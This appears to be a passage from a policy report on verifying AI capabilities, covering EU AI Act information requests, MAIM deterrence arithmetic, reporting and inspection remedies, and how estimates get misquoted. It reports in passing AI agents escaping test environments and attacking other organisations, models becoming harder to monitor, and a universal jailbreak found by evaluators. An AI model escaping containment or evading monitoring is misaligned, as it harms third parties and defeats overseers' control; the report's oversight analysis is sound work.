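In November, civil society groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

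Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. If nearly every serious developer has a model above the threshold, passing it is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. The threshold still gives the Commission a list of large models to ask about, and outside analysts have no such list.

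### The first requests for information

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of questions covered the security of models, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies because they had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

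On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

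Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had answered the first requests and had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still didn't have a complete picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Even with a legal duty to report, a company can't pass on information it doesn't have.

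By early December there was no fine or public finding against either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission contacted both companies in October, so there may have been a round of questions before the one in November.

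It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act has exemptions for research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission may have the least power over models that companies use only internally, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

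### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect states to use such estimates to decide whether to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give that rival lasting dominance. The threatened state might start with hacking and bomb data centres if that failed. If every government expects this, they argue, none has much to gain from rushing ahead. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

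Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objects that governments can't observe each other's AI progress well enough for this to work. They can count chips and data centres, but a better training method may leave no visible trace. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 5% of a rival's large AI projects are dangerous, and that a government's analysts flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. The probability that a flagged project is dangerous is

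0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 32%

About two out of three flagged projects would be harmless. But if the government thinks missing a dangerous project is nine times as bad as attacking a harmless one, it would attack any project with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, which includes every flagged project.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have defended the idea against critics by arguing that deterrence doesn't require perfect visibility. They say that governments can learn a lot from spies and hackers, and that a project large enough to threaten a government would need staff and computing power that are hard to hide.

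The arithmetic supports them on missed projects. Say that a government would gain G from a secret project that succeeds and lose L if a rival discovers and sabotages it. It is better off without the project if

chance of discovery > G / (G + L)

If the loss is three times the gain, a 25% chance of discovery is enough.

But the reply is weaker on false alarms. If a rival would attack 30% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones, a government that sticks to harmless projects lowers its risk of attack by only 10 percentage points, so it has little reason to hold back. For the threat to work, the rival has to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, which is much harder than noticing that a large project exists.

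An agreement between states would also require them to observe each other, but a mistake would usually do less harm. A government that suspects a violation could ask for an explanation or an inspection before doing anything irreversible. According to Uuk, the EU was still trying to win support for a global AI pact in November 2026. Virkkunen said it was doing so through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

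### Ways to get the missing information

Governments can also try to reduce the uncertainty. This table compares four ways of doing so and their status in early December 2026.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | large training runs, serious incidents | whatever the developer hides or hasn't noticed | in force in the EU |
| Outside evaluators | what a particular model can do | other models and later versions | external testing required in the EU for very capable models; deeper access mostly voluntary |
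| Declared assumptions | how an estimate could be wrong | assumptions that nobody recognised | proposed |
| Inspection | models, code and records | models and sites that inspectors don't know about | EU can demand access to models; no international inspections like the IAEA's |

#### Mandatory reporting

Mandatory reporting works best when someone else can check the reports. For chips, CNAS proposed that exporters notify the US government of every export, re-export and change of ownership. Analysts could then compare these records with the chips that owners can account for, and would depend much less on guesses about the share of smuggled chips that investigators find.

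CNAS also wanted chips to have software that lets owners prove the chips are not in China. This could show which chips had disappeared and who had exported them. A chip that stopped responding might have been smuggled, broken or switched off, so officials would need to know how often honest owners' chips stop responding.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company deliberately leaves out of its reports. Mätzler notes that the EU's AI Office has opened a channel for them. CNAS recommends paying people who report export violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays those who report financial violations. CNAS estimates that the SEC's programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011.

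#### Outside evaluators

Virkkunen says that the AI Act requires providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. METR's study at Anthropic shows how much more evaluators can learn inside a company than from outside.

Access to one version of a model may not be enough to assess the safeguards on the released one. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards on all the harmful requests they tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this, but Transformer reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. An analyst could therefore describe the earlier safeguards with some confidence but would have to rely on OpenAI's account of the released ones.

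#### Declared assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and that outside experts review those assumptions. For an existing model, the assumptions include that the testers have thought of every serious threat, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

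Developers need more assumptions to forecast what a future model can do, including that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous capability does. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently justify this assumption, because nobody can predict how much additional compute separates the two.

They also propose stopping development if the justifications are inadequate. Since they think many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, the rule could halt work on leading models altogether. A government could require the list without adopting the rule. It would then know which claims to question first, though it would learn nothing directly about what a model can do.

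#### Inspection

The EU has gone furthest towards inspection. It has rules for evaluating models, and the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced ones itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had used its power to demand access to a model.

These powers apply to providers covered by the Act. They wouldn't let European inspectors into a secret government programme in China or the United States. Those governments would have to agree to inspections, as they do with the IAEA.

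### How ratings are misused

Officials may plan for the worst case and then treat it as the most likely one. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of compute, and each thinks the other could have anywhere from 60 to 160. If both build up to 160 to be safe, and keep responding to the same relative uncertainty, each will have 256 units after the second round and about 410 after the third. Each would then have about four times the compute it started with, although neither wanted more than the other had.

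The Action Plan could encourage a similar cycle because it describes a race and treats risks in American models as a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Each American advance could then become evidence of a coming foreign threat, and so a reason for the next advance. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that "the AI" would win a US–China AI race.

Preparing for the worst case can still be right when missing a capability would do great harm. But the analyst should not let that harm affect her probability estimate. If she raises her estimate from 10% to 30% to be safe, and the official then uses a low threshold for action for the same reason, they have allowed for the same danger twice.

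A fixed threshold also encourages actors to stay just below it. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the US export rules, and the chip was still very useful for running models. An AI developer could stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to avoid the EU's presumption, or use better methods to get the same capability with less compute. The Commission can still classify such a model by its capabilities, but it would first have to find out what they are.

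People also drop qualifications when they repeat a rating. CNAS warns that its smuggling figure describes a range of possible outcomes, not a count of confirmed cases, but someone who quotes only "140,000 chips" omits that warning. In the coverage of the EU's requests, someone who saw only Bloomberg's headline that Anthropic and OpenAI "Face Formal EU Probes" might think that the proceedings had already begun. In the article, Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open them and that the decision could slip to January.

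Analysts can make it less likely that an estimate is quoted without its uncertainty by putting both in the sentence people will want to quote. Epoch AI's summary of its smuggling report begins with "between 290,000 and 1.6 million" H100e and gives the median afterwards. A journalist can still quote only the median, but would have to skip the range that comes before it.
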